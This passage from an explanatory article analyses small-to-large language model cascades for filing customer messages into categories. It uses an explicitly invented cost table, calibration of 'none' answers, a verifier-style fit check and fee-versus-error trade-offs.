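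Stretching can lower C(small). If a small model is as confident that sponsorship belongs under billing as it is about a real billing query, it keeps the sponsorship request instead of passing it to the large model. If it is more confident in its stretches than in its correct replies, C(small) is negative and the cascade does worse than chance. We can't tell from Burleigh's cases how often this happens, because every one had a right answer.

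A small model that gives an empty reply isn't always unsure of the answer. *VAREX* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, found that some small models left most fields empty because they lacked the capacity to finish the task. It therefore makes sense to forward a small model's empty replies as well as its uncertain ones.

### A design for the five-category shop

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 messages, of which 900 fit one category and 100 fit none. Filing a message correctly saves $1 of staff time, misfiling it costs $3, and leaving it for the staff saves and costs nothing. By the answering rule, the shop should accept a category only if the category has more than a 75% chance of being right. These costs and all the results in the table below are invented.

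Both models get a form with "none" as a sixth value and an instruction that they may use it. In the cascades, the small model hands the larger one every "none" and every filing where its confidence is below the cut-off. The two versions of the cascade differ only in whether the small model has low confidence when it stretches one of the other five values to fit.

| Design | Filed correctly | Misfiled, a category fits | Misfiled, nothing fits | Left unfiled, a category fits | Net saving |
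|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no "none" value | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | $200 |
| Small model, "none" allowed | 780 | 80 | 60 | 40 | $360 |
| Cascade, low confidence in 50 of 60 stretches | 858 | 30 | 19 | 12 | $711 |
| Cascade, low confidence in 6 of 60 stretches | 858 | 30 | 59 | 12 | $591 |
| The same cascade with a fit check | 864 | 22 | 24 | 14 | $726 |
| Large model for everything | 858 | 18 | 10 | 24 | $774 |

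In the second cascade, the large model barely reduces stretching. The small model alone misfiles 60 of the messages that fit no category, and the cascade misfiles 59. The cascade passes 46 of these messages to the large model, but the small model had already correctly declined 40 of them. Passing on 46 at random would have left only about 37 misfiled.

A test with only valid messages would not reveal the problem. The small model keeps 720 valid messages and files 700 of them correctly, or 97%. But it also files 54 messages that fit no category, so only 90% of all its filings are correct. The shop could detect this by having a person check a random 5% of the confident filings. Of those roughly 39 messages, two or three should fit no category.

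The fit check is a verifier that examines each message the small model is about to file and passes doubtful ones to the large model. In this example it catches 38 of the 54 confident stretches and wrongly flags 35 of the 700 correct filings. The large model gets nearly all of those 35 right, so flagging them costs the shop little. If they went straight to the staff instead, each would cost the shop $1 in lost savings.

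The large model needs a different safeguard. It seldom stretches a category to fit a message, but it leaves 24 valid messages unfiled, twice as many as the cascades without the check. Staff already read the unfiled messages, so they can record which ones had a valid category. If that number grows after a change of model or prompt, the shop can loosen the instruction or lower the cut-off.

At these costs, the shop shouldn't use a cascade. In Burleigh's study, 1,000 decisions cost $1.64 with Haiku and $9.49 with Opus. At those prices, the better of the two cascades without a fit check would save the shop about $5 in fees but lose it $63 through extra misfilings. It would save money overall only if the saving from a correct filing and the cost of a misfiling were both less than about a twelfth as large, or around 8 cents and 25 cents. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* also predicts that a single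 large model will be the better choice once errors become expensive enough. Speed could still justify a cascade in a live chat, since Burleigh's three cascades cut the typical waiting time by 61% to 82%.
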